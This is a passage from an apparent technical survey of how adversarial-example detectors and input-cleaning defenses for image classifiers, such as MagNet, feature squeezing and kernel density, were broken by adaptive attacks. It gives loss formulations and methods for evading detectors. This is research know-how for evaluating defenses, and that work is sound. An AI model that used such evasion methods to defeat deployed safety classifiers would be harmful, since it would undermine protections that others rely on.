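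The table gives the mean L2 distances that a fully informed attacker needed, for the schemes where Carlini and Wagner report one:

| Scheme | Proposed by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra class in the classifier | Grosse and colleagues | 2.26 | Up by less than 5% |
| Separate network | Gong and colleagues | 2.31 | Up by less than 5% |
| Network reading inner layers | Metzen and colleagues | Not tested | 0.227 |
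| Kernel density | Feinman and colleagues | 3.81 | Ordinary attack sufficed |
| Dropout randomness | Feinman and colleagues | 3.68 | 1.1 |

### Second networks

Grosse and colleagues trained a network, made adversarial examples for it, and trained a new network with those examples as an additional class. An informed attacker doesn't need G here, because the new class is just another competing class in the logit margin. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate yes-or-no network on the same kind of data. G was designed for this case.

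Both schemes did well against an attacker unaware of them. When Carlini and Wagner trained them on examples from the L2 attack, the schemes caught 98.5% and 98% of new ones on MNIST. They caught targeted examples even after training only on untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, where neither group had claimed success, catching 70% of adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of natural ones.

The informed attacks succeeded every time, and the two schemes raised the mean distance on MNIST by only 10% and 13%. For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the defended network on the other. With or without Grosse's scheme, 98% of the examples transferred, and the scheme raised their mean distance only from 5.1 to 5.3. An attacker with limited knowledge would probably have had to alter the digits visibly in either case,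 since Carlini and Wagner write elsewhere in the paper that people can begin to notice changes at a distance of 3.81.

Metzen and colleagues attached their detection network to the inner layers of a classifier for CIFAR-10. It caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the L2 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% while flagging 28% of natural images. They found the detector hard to train, so a better version may exist. That possibility matters less for the informed attack, which used G again and raised the mean distance by 34%, to 0.227. The increase is small in absolute terms, from a root-mean-square change of 0.8 brightness levels per color value to about one.

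The examples also transferred between two such detectors trained on different halves of the data, with a success rate of 84%. A higher confidence κ raised the rate to 98% and increased distortion by 28%. The paper attributes these figures to MNIST, apparently by mistake, since it also says the scheme applies only to CIFAR-10.

### Principal components

Three schemes relied on principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns. The patterns are ordered by how much the training images vary along them, so the first few account for most of the variation and the last ones for almost none.

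Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the late patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are nearly always black because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The last 74 of the 784 patterns are concentrated on those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. The L2 attack brightens some border pixels slightly, which is enough to put unusual weight on these patterns. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by leaving the late patterns unchanged.

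Bhagoji and colleagues discarded the late patterns and trained a classifier on the first K. Carlini and Wagner built 26 such classifiers, with K from 9 to 784. The one with K = 25 was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the version that kept every pattern. But these were small networks without convolutional layers, and even the best of them was less accurate and easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt each image from its first K patterns and gave it to a convolutional network, discarding the late patterns no longer made the network harder to fool. The adversarial examples in these tests changed only the first K patterns, so they would also have passed Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

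To detect adversarial examples, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the principal components of each convolutional layer's output and accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. On ImageNet, their first classifier had caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tested the scheme on MNIST with examples from their L2 attack, the first classifier caught 62% of them but also flagged 37% of natural images.

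Because every classifier must accept an image, such errors add up. If five independent classifiers each flagged 37% of natural images, together they would flag 90%. The full scheme flagged 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so it was unusable on those datasets even without an attack. Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat the test on ImageNet, where the scheme had originally worked.

### Comparing distributions

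Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images. It uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far a suspect batch is from a batch of natural images. It then repeatedly shuffles the two batches together, splits them in half, and measures the distance between the halves. If these distances are rarely as large as the original one, the two batches probably come from different distributions.

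This test failed even though the attacker did nothing to evade it. It detected no significant difference between natural images and 100 adversarial examples on MNIST, or 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need major changes before they could detect adversarial examples.

Feinman and colleagues applied a statistical idea to single images. Their detector takes the output h(x) of the network's last hidden layer and compares it with the outputs for the training images s that share x's predicted label t:

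KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|)·Σₛ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²)

The result is a kernel density estimate. It is high when x lies close to many training images of its class, and the detector flags x if the estimate falls below a threshold. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which distant images would score highest.)

On CIFAR-10 the idea didn't work at all. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image, so the detector would have trusted it more. On MNIST it did catch the standard attack's examples, and Carlini and Wagner had to add a second term to the loss:

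minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0))

Here ℓ is the usual logit-margin loss, and ε is the median of −log KDE over the training set, so the new term reaches zero when the adversarial example has a higher density than half of the training images. The logarithm keeps the term's scale manageable. For example, with a single training image at a squared distance of 20σ² from x, the density is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and hardly changes when x moves, but its negative logarithm is 20 and changes steadily.

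The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, then used that image as the starting point for the full problem, so each stage could have its own c. To save time, it estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender used, did equally well.

The informed attack raised the mean distance by 86%, more than for any other scheme on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector amounts to a nearest-neighbor classifier, a method already known to resist attacks on MNIST. A defender who tested the detector only on MNIST would have had good reason to trust it.

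### Blurring and dropout

Li and colleagues' second scheme replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it before classifying the image. This undid 80% of the standard attack's examples, and an attacker who relied on higher confidence alone had to triple the distortion for examples to still work after the blur. But a convolutional layer can do the same averaging, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the longer network. The mean distortion didn't rise.

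Dropout, the random switching-off of units, was much harder to beat. Feinman and colleagues left it on while classifying, so that the same image could get different outputs each time. They expected natural images to keep their label and adversarial ones to waver. With Fᵣ(x) as the probabilities from run r, the uncertainty over L runs is

U(x) = (1/L)·Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L)·Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

U is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged an image if U was above 0.02. This limit is strict enough that a single confident disagreement gets an image flagged. If the network is certain of one class in 29 runs and of another class in the remaining run, U is 1 − (29² + 1²)/30², or 0.064.

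The detector caught 75% of the standard L2 attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner first reused the extra class, giving it the score

(1 + U(x) − τ)·maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where τ is the threshold. In principle this has the same useful property as before, because the extra class wins exactly when U exceeds τ. In practice the attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples.

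U is computed from the probabilities F, which Carlini and Wagner had kept out of their own loss, although the formula appears to use logits. When the network is confident in each run, the slope of U is almost zero, even if the runs disagree about the label, and no single value of c works for the whole optimization. A researcher who stopped at this loss might have reported that the defense withstood an informed attack.

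Their second attempt dropped U altogether. If nearly every random version of the network gives the target label with confidence, the uncertainty will be low anyway. They therefore sampled K versions of the network, fixed the dropout choices in each, and added up the ordinary losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σₖ ℓₖ(x′), where ℓₖ is the logit-margin loss for version k

Suppose κ is 0 and the target trails by 2 in one version, leads by 5 in a second and trails by 0.5 in a third. The total loss is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Without the cutoff at zero it would be −2.5, because the lead in the second version would outweigh the failures in the other two. With the cutoff, the loss reaches zero only when all the sampled versions choose the target. The paper calls ℓ′ an average, but the formula is a sum. The two differ by a factor of K, which the search for c compensates for.

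This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was about five times the baseline, or about five brightness levels per color value. Carlini and Wagner describe these changes as imperceptible. On MNIST, the distance was 3.68, which they call the largest any of the schemes required, though kernel density required 3.81.

An image that fools many random versions of one network is also likely to fool a different network. The MNIST examples fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner therefore credited the scheme with making an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as a transfer attack. They called it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken" and considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

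### Why detection is so hard

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. The failure of ten detectors can't prove that no such property exists, and their experiments used only two datasets of small images and one distance metric. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a theorem that gives a more general reason to doubt detectors.

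Suppose a defense with a detector is robust at distance ε around an image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε. Tramèr uses it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the defense accepts x̂, return its label.
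2. If not, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the defense accepts, and return that image's label.

If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, the search always finds an image, because x itself is within range and the defense accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε from x and has the right label.

The search would take far too long to run on a real network. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a shortage of training data, not of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim about detection at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

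By this standard, 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The sample includes three of the papers in the 2017 study. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on ImageNet, for instance, implied a classifier with at least 76% accuracy when an attacker could change each value by 5/255. The best existing classifier that Tramèr compared it with had 30% accuracy.

The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. A robust classifier can be converted into a detector that is robust at twice the distance, though this also takes a lot of computation. For defenses with mathematical guarantees, results match the prediction closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector achieved 37% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier achieved 39% at 4/255. So allowing a defense to reject images only about doubles the distance at which it is robust.

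### Testing a detector properly

Much of Carlini and Wagner's advice follows from particular failures. They recommend testing against strong iterative attacks, since six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even when the attacker knew nothing about them. They also ask researchers to show that a fully informed attack fails, and to test on more than MNIST, where the blank borders and the kernel density estimate had both made detection look more promising than it was.

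They also want researchers to report true and false positive rates instead of a single accuracy figure, ideally including the share of attacks caught when the detector flags only 1% of natural images. The inner-layer detector shows why. If 10 of 1,000 images were adversarial, it would catch about 8 of them but also flag about 277 natural ones.

Carlini and Wagner's last recommendation is to release the code. They could not get the code for seven of the ten schemes, even on request, so they wrote their own versions. If a scheme performed poorly against an attacker unaware of the detector, the cause may therefore have been a detail they got wrong. A similar question arose over AmI, a later detector. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) attacked it with 6,705 Carlini–Wagner examples and concluded that AmI's outstanding accuracy came from tuning a single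 setting.

An informed attack can also be badly designed, as the first attempt on dropout was. Many researchers minimize the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe how the optimizer may then keep lowering the detector's score long after the image has evaded the detector, while the classifier still gives the right label. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker uses the permitted change on a goal already met.

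Carlini and Wagner's losses partly avoid this waste. The logit margin takes the maximum over the rival classes, so the detector drops out of G's loss once its score falls below another class's. The kernel density term likewise can't go below zero. Bryniarski and colleagues applied the same principle to each step of the attack. A step lowers the classifier's loss if the image doesn't yet have the target label, and lowers the detector's score if it does.

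Fooling the classifier and evading the detector often conflict, so the attack removes from each step toward one goal the part that would affect the other. Suppose the classifier's loss has the gradient (3, 4) and the detector's score has the gradient (−1, 0). A step along (−3, −4) lowers the loss but raises the score. Removing the first component leaves (0, −4), which still lowers the loss and, for a small step, doesn't change the score.

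With this method, they reduced four newer detectors to 0% accuracy. One was a "honeypot" defense, which plants easy-to-find weaknesses in the network so that attacks exploiting them can be detected. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the new attack succeeded every time under the same limit.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors still do far better against attackers who are unaware of them, and none of the new single-image detectors described here reliably stops an informed attacker on its own. Some evaluations don't test against an informed attacker. *VoteAlign* (November 2026) tests a detector for the image-and-text model CLIP on images produced by strong attacks such as APGD and AutoAttack, but those attacks target only the classifier.

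Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested their detector against attackers who knew about it and attackers who didn't. It looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, using small networks trained to reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last one. It also checks whether slight transformations of the image change the prediction more than they should. On CIFAR-10, the detector was nearly perfect against attackers unaware of it, including those using Carlini–Wagner.

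Under the orthogonal attack, with changes of up to 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the system kept 33.7% robust accuracy. This is the share of initially correct images on which the attacker couldn't both change the label and escape detection. An older detector, BEYOND, kept 13.8%, and the four that Bryniarski and colleagues had broken kept 0%. These results depend heavily on the size of the permitted change. At a smaller limit of 0.01, one of those four still kept 62.6%.

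A simple weighted sum of the two goals worked better here than the orthogonal attack, leaving 21% to 23%. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for the detector's score, and the largest worked best at every false alarm rate they report, so an even larger one might have worked better. They acknowledge that stronger attacks remain to be tried.

Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the figure to about 93%. Tramèr's theorem can be used to check this roughly. If the classifier labels 85% of natural images correctly, 93% of those is about 79% of all images, and false alarms could lower that to 74%. The theorem would then imply a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% Tramèr gives for the best one in his comparison. The result is therefore believable, but the adversarially trained classifier probably accounts for much of it.

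Detectors can also be trained adversarially. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the original classifier and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. In tests on three datasets, informed attacks with a limit of 8/255 got 51% to 58% of their examples past the verifier. Against four common detectors, 97% to 100% got through when the attacker targeted each detector's own score. Without adversarial training, the verifier did no better than those four detectors, and 99.8% of examples got past it on CIFAR-10.

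An L2 attack in the Carlini–Wagner style got about 95% of its examples past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 38% on STL-10, which has larger images. Part of the difference may come from the attack's L2 limit of 3.0, which is looser than a limit of 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10 images but tighter on full-size STL-10 images. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 on a full-size STL-10 image.

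*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same researchers, adapts a detector from one network to another and has better-looking results. Under four informed attacks, including one with a logit-margin loss, the detector scored an adversarial image higher than a natural one 87.7% of the time on average. At its fixed threshold, however, its accuracy was only 70.8%, where guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of adversarial and natural images. In every experiment, the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. They cut the classifier's accuracy to 9% while many examples were still detectable, as one would expect if they used more of the perturbation than they needed on the classifier.

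A batch of images gives the defender more evidence than a single image. *USAD* revives the statistical test that failed in 2017, but it compares the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. It measures how widely the features spread across a batch and how much they vary when random noise disturbs each image. With false alarms held to 5%, it detected every batch of 10 ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10. When the attacker also minimized the test statistic, the test still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and all batches of 30 or more. Against the measure of spread alone, this kind of attack cut detection on batches of 10 from 100% to 18.6%, so the test needed both measures. This is the strongest recent result against an informed attacker, although the test's designers also designed the attack, and the test can't identify which image in a batch is adversarial.

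Other detectors flag sequences of suspiciously similar queries. They apply only when the attacker has no access to the model's gradients and must query it repeatedly. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an adaptive attack called OARS got past the detector proposed in that paper, but only by adding substantial noise to the images.

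## Breaking defenses that clean the input or combine several checks

Most of the ten detectors tried to identify adversarial images without changing them. Other defenses from 2017 change the image before classifying it, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. Some also combine several checks, so that one may catch what another misses. Their designers reported good results against Carlini–Wagner examples made for the classifier without the defense. Attackers then beat them, usually by running the same L2 attack against the classifier and defense together.

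### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defense from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Theirs learn only from natural images, so they should copy natural images well and others badly. MagNet uses an autoencoder AE in two ways:

- A detector rejects the image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, two more detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x) and reject the image if they differ too much.
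- A reformer replaces every image that passes with AE(x), and the classifier labels the replacement.

The two parts are meant to complement each other. A large change should cause a large reconstruction error, and the reformer should undo a small change.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense. On MNIST, MagNet rejected or correctly labeled 99.5% of the L2 attack's examples, 99.8% of the L∞ attack's and 92.0% of the L0 attack's. The figures on CIFAR-10 were 93.7%, 83.0% and 77.5%. Raising the confidence κ, even to 40, didn't help the L2 attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, MagNet did worst at medium confidence, where the changes were too large for the reformer to correct and too small for the detectors to catch, but it still rejected or correctly labeled over 80% of the examples. The defense lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.4%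 to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Meng and Chen didn't claim that MagNet could stop an attacker who had its parameters. When they ran the L2 attack through a known reformer, every example succeeded. They proposed choosing the reformer at random so that the attacker wouldn't know which one was in use. For CIFAR-10, they chose from eight autoencoders, trained with a term that encouraged them to differ. An example made for one autoencoder failed more than 90% of the time on any other, and accuracy with the random choice was about 81%. But the attacker in this test targeted only one autoencoder at a time, with κ set to 0.

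### An attack on 32 autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many autoencoders at once. Their attacker knows MagNet's design and has the classifier, but doesn't have the defender's autoencoders. The attacker trains 32 others and looks for an image that gets past them all:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·ℓc(x′) + d·ℓd(x′)

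ℓc(x′) = Σⱼ max(max over i≠t of Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ)

ℓd(x′) = Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ is a reformer, Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. The first loss adds up the usual logit margins computed after each reformer. The second is zero once every detector accepts the image. As in the attack on dropout, each term has its own cutoff. The attack searches for c and d together.

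To help the examples transfer to the defender's autoencoders, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 instead of 0 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%. An image that passes the stricter detectors has some margin on the defender's.

The attack produced the chosen label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 distance rose 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the number of autoencoders or the other settings, so a more careful attacker could probably do better. They advise anyone who relies on secret parameters to test the defense with examples made on a local copy of it, not just on an unprotected network.

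### An attacker who has never heard of MagNet

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past MagNet with less information. Like Meng and Chen, they made untargeted examples for the undefended classifier, but they used the elastic-net attack (EAD) as well as the L2 attack. On MNIST, MagNet handled about 90% or more of the L2 attack's examples at every confidence they tried, but only 9.7% of EAD's at confidence κ = 15 (with β = 0.1). On CIFAR-10, EAD succeeded up to 79.8% of the time and the L2 attack up to 52%.

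At κ = 15 on MNIST, EAD's examples were farther from the originals than the L2 attack's, with a mean L2 distance of 2.80 against 1.48. The greater distance alone doesn't explain EAD's success, because raising κ also enlarges the L2 attack's perturbations, yet no more than about a tenth of its examples ever got past MagNet. MagNet seems to be weaker against concentrated changes. In Meng and Chen's earlier tests on MNIST, it had done worst against the L0 attack. The paper's L1 distances can't be used to check this explanation because they are wrong as printed. The table gives EAD an L1 distance of 0.433 and an L2 distance of 2.80, but an L1 distance can never be smaller than the corresponding L2 distance.

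Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet but couldn't reproduce the original paper's strong results, so the exact percentages may depend on the training. They also tried to strengthen MagNet by adding the two probability-comparing detectors to the MNIST version. This cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Larger autoencoders, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3, left EAD's best rate at 94.3% on MNIST and raised it to 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

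As Lu and colleagues say, their EAD attack on MagNet needs a weaker assumption than the attack with 32 autoencoders. EAD's attacker needs the classifier but doesn't have to know that a defense exists, while the other attacker must know MagNet's design and be able to train copies of it. But EAD accepted any wrong label, whereas the attack with 32 autoencoders produced one the attacker chose, succeeded more often, and needed a smaller mean L2 distance on MNIST, 2.25 against 2.80.

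### APE-GAN and "Efficient Defenses"

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, also cleaned the image before classifying it. They used a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. They trained the generator to recover the original image from an adversarial one, using only adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The generator's loss combines the pixel error with a term for fooling the discriminator.

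Cleaning reduced the classifier's error on L2 Carlini–Wagner examples from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is only about 10 percentage points above the classifier's 20.2% error on unaltered images. Shen and colleagues called these white-box attacks, but the attacker had access only to the classifier, so the attacks did not account for the generator.

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) added Gaussian noise to the training images and capped the output of every unit so that a small disturbance couldn't keep growing from layer to layer. They reported that an attacker would then need to make changes large enough for people to see.

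Their theoretical argument for the limit is weak. They prove that changing an image by any amount moves the output by at most t‖**1**‖, where **1** is a list of ones. But this is the greatest possible distance between any two lists of numbers from 0 to t. The bound is the same for a tiny change as for a completely different image, so it can't rule out adversarial examples.

Neither defense required a new attack. For APE-GAN, Carlini and Wagner replaced Z(x′) in the logit margin with Z(G(x′)), where G is the generator, and optimized through both networks. For "Efficient Defenses", they ran the L2 attack on the defended network as it stood. Both attacks always gave the chosen label. The table shows the mean L2 distances, with those for MagNet for comparison:

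| Defense | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "Efficient Defenses" | 2.04 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that all three defenses increased the distance by about the same amount, roughly 30%, though the individual figures range from 6% for APE-GAN on MNIST to 67% for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10. In "Efficient Defenses", nearly all the benefit came from the noise. On MNIST, noise alone raised the distance to 2.66, slightly more than noise and the limit together, while the limit alone raised it only to 2.14. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of this defense because they couldn't get the code.

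APE-GAN failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which found adversarial images that the generator made worse. After cleaning, their mean distance from the originals was 5.8, up from 4.3, and faint lines had become more visible.

### Feature squeezing

An image has far more detail than a classifier needs, and an attacker can hide changes in the surplus. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, removed some of the detail and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They used two main methods, or squeezers:

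- Color reduction rounds each value to fewer levels. With one bit, everything below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest becomes 1, so raising a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect.
- Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A single white pixel surrounded by black ones disappears.

Color reduction works best against small changes to many pixels, and smoothing works best against large changes to a few. For color images, the defense adds a second kind of smoothing that averages similar patches from a wider area.

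The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version, then scores each squeezed version by adding up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. If a two-class network gives (0.1, 0.9) before squeezing and (0.8, 0.2) after, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. The detector rejects the image if the highest score is above a threshold, chosen so that about 5% of natural images are rejected.

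Feature squeezing caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attackers were unaware of the defense. It caught every L2 Carlini–Wagner example on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 21% of fast gradient sign examples on CIFAR-10. The stronger Carlini–Wagner attack was easier to detect, probably because its changes are smaller and squeezing removes them more easily. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier note by the same researchers, reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

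### Attacking the squeezers separately and together

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei, Carlini and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked each squeezer on its own, then the detector that combines the squeezers.

To attack smoothing, they treated the median filter as an extra layer of the network, as Carlini and Wagner had done with blurring. Color reduction was harder because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They ran the optimizer on the network without rounding, checked after every step whether the rounded image was misclassified, and repeated this from several random starting points. For the combined detector, they used the gradients of the original and smoothed versions and kept only images whose score was below 0.3076, the detector's threshold at the time.

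All of these attacks succeeded on every image, with these mean L2 distances:

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing, 2-by-2 window | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Color reduction, to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10 | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling color reduction alone. Warren He and colleagues describe the resulting L2 distortion of 4.76 as still very small, which is doubtful. It is a root-mean-square change of 43 brightness levels per pixel, and it exceeds 3.81, the level at which Carlini and Wagner had said people begin to notice.

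On CIFAR-10, the combination appears to be easier to fool than color reduction alone, probably because the attack on color reduction had to search without a useful gradient. An adversarial image that passes the combined detector gets similar probabilities before and after color reduction, so it will usually fool the color-reduced classifier too. The smallest distortion that fools color reduction is therefore probably no more than about 0.6.

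Xu and colleagues replied by running this attack on their own MNIST network, with a much lower threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label counted as success, and 44% and 24% of the time for two kinds of targeted attack. Limiting each pixel's change to 0.3 cut these rates to 1%, 0% and 0%. But they applied the limit by clipping finished perturbations, which weakens an attack much more than optimizing within the limit does.

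They also tried choosing the color cutoff at random around 0.5, which reduced the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, with larger changes to the images.

### Raising the confidence instead

The detector catches an adversarial image only if squeezing changes the classifier's answer. As with rounding, a wrong label with a large lead over the others can lose some of that lead and still win. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, therefore ran the ordinary L2 attack with κ raised above the 10 used in the original tests. Their attack doesn't use the squeezers.

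They used the same MNIST network and threshold as Xu and colleagues, though not the same 100 images, which allows a rough comparison with the attack designed for the detector. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean L2 distance of the examples:

| Goal | Attack designed for the detector | L2 attack, κ = 30 | L2 attack, κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68%, 2.80 | 64%, 3.02 | 87%, 3.59 |
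| The next digit | 44%, 4.14 | 67%, 3.97 | 97%, 4.94 |
| The least likely digit | 24%, 4.67 | 91%, 4.81 | 100%, 5.72 |

When the attacker chose the wrong label, the attack that ignored the detector did much better than the adaptive attack at similar distances. The low threshold may explain this, because a score below 0.0029 practically requires full confidence in the wrong label both before and after squeezing, and a high κ produces that confidence. The success rates of 44% and 24% are therefore better evidence about the adaptive attack than about the detector.

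On CIFAR-10, the untargeted L2 attack's success rate rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, while the mean distance rose from 0.27 to 1.42 (about 6.5 brightness levels per color value). On MNIST at κ = 20, EAD's untargeted success rate was 80%, compared with 15% for the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the two tied at κ = 30 and the L2 attack was slightly ahead at κ = 50, although Sharma and Chen say that EAD won in all cases.

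### An ensemble of specialists

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) noticed that adversarial examples made from one class tend to be misclassified as one of just a few others. For each class, they trained one network on the classes that account for at least 80% of these misclassifications and another on the remaining classes. They also added a general network, for a total of 21 networks for MNIST's ten digits.

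Each digit belongs to one of the two groups in every pair, so ten specialists and the general network can vote for it. If all 11 agree, the system averages their probabilities. If even one disagrees, it averages the probabilities from all 21 networks. The ten specialists not trained on the winning digit should give it almost no probability, which brings the average down to about one half or less, and the system can reject the image for low confidence.

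Abbasi and Gagné tested their ensemble only on examples made for a different network. Warren He and colleagues attacked it directly, adding up the losses of all the networks that could vote for the target class. For every MNIST image, they made the vote unanimous and wrong, at a mean L2 distance of 2.50 from the original.

They report this as 81% more than for a single network, which probably overstates the benefit. The baseline appears to be the 1.38 from the squeezing tests, where any wrong label counted as a success, while the attack on the ensemble had to produce a randomly chosen one. Carlini and Wagner's original L2 attack needed 1.76 for random targets on an ordinary MNIST network. The increase over that figure is about 42%, though the networks differ.

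*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), which tests a later version of the idea, reports that white-box attacks succeed considerably less often against its ensemble than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble. That may only mean that the attack had trouble with the voting rule.

### Joining three detectors

Feature squeezing and the specialists were designed as combinations. Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors from the previous section that were not designed to work together: Gong's separate network, Metzen's network on the inner layers, and Feinman's kernel density estimate. The resulting defense rejects an image if any of the three detectors does. To attack it, they used the highest of the three detector scores as the detector score in the combined classifier G.

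On CIFAR-10, the mean distance rose from 0.11 for the unprotected network to 0.18, an increase of about 60% that still left the changes imperceptible. To find out why the detectors didn't help one another more, He and colleagues made examples against each one separately and tried them on the other two:

| Examples made to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
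| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

They conclude that transfer made the attack easier. This is clearest for Feinman's detector, which caught only 4% to 8% of the examples that had fooled one of the other detectors, so adding it helped the defender little. But transfer can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on all three worked even though only about a fifth of the examples made for Feinman's detector fooled either of the other two.

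Geometry helps explain why combining checks adds little protection. Suppose each check requires the image to move a distance d in some direction, and the directions are perpendicular. The shortest move that satisfies k checks has length d√k, so even four unrelated checks only double the distance. If the directions partly agree, as transfer suggests, the distance is smaller still. Real networks aren't linear, but an image has thousands of values that the optimizer can adjust to meet several requirements at once. Combining checks would raise the distance much more if fooling one made another harder to fool, but none of these combinations seems to have had that property to any great extent.

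## Where the standard attack falls short and what later attacks changed

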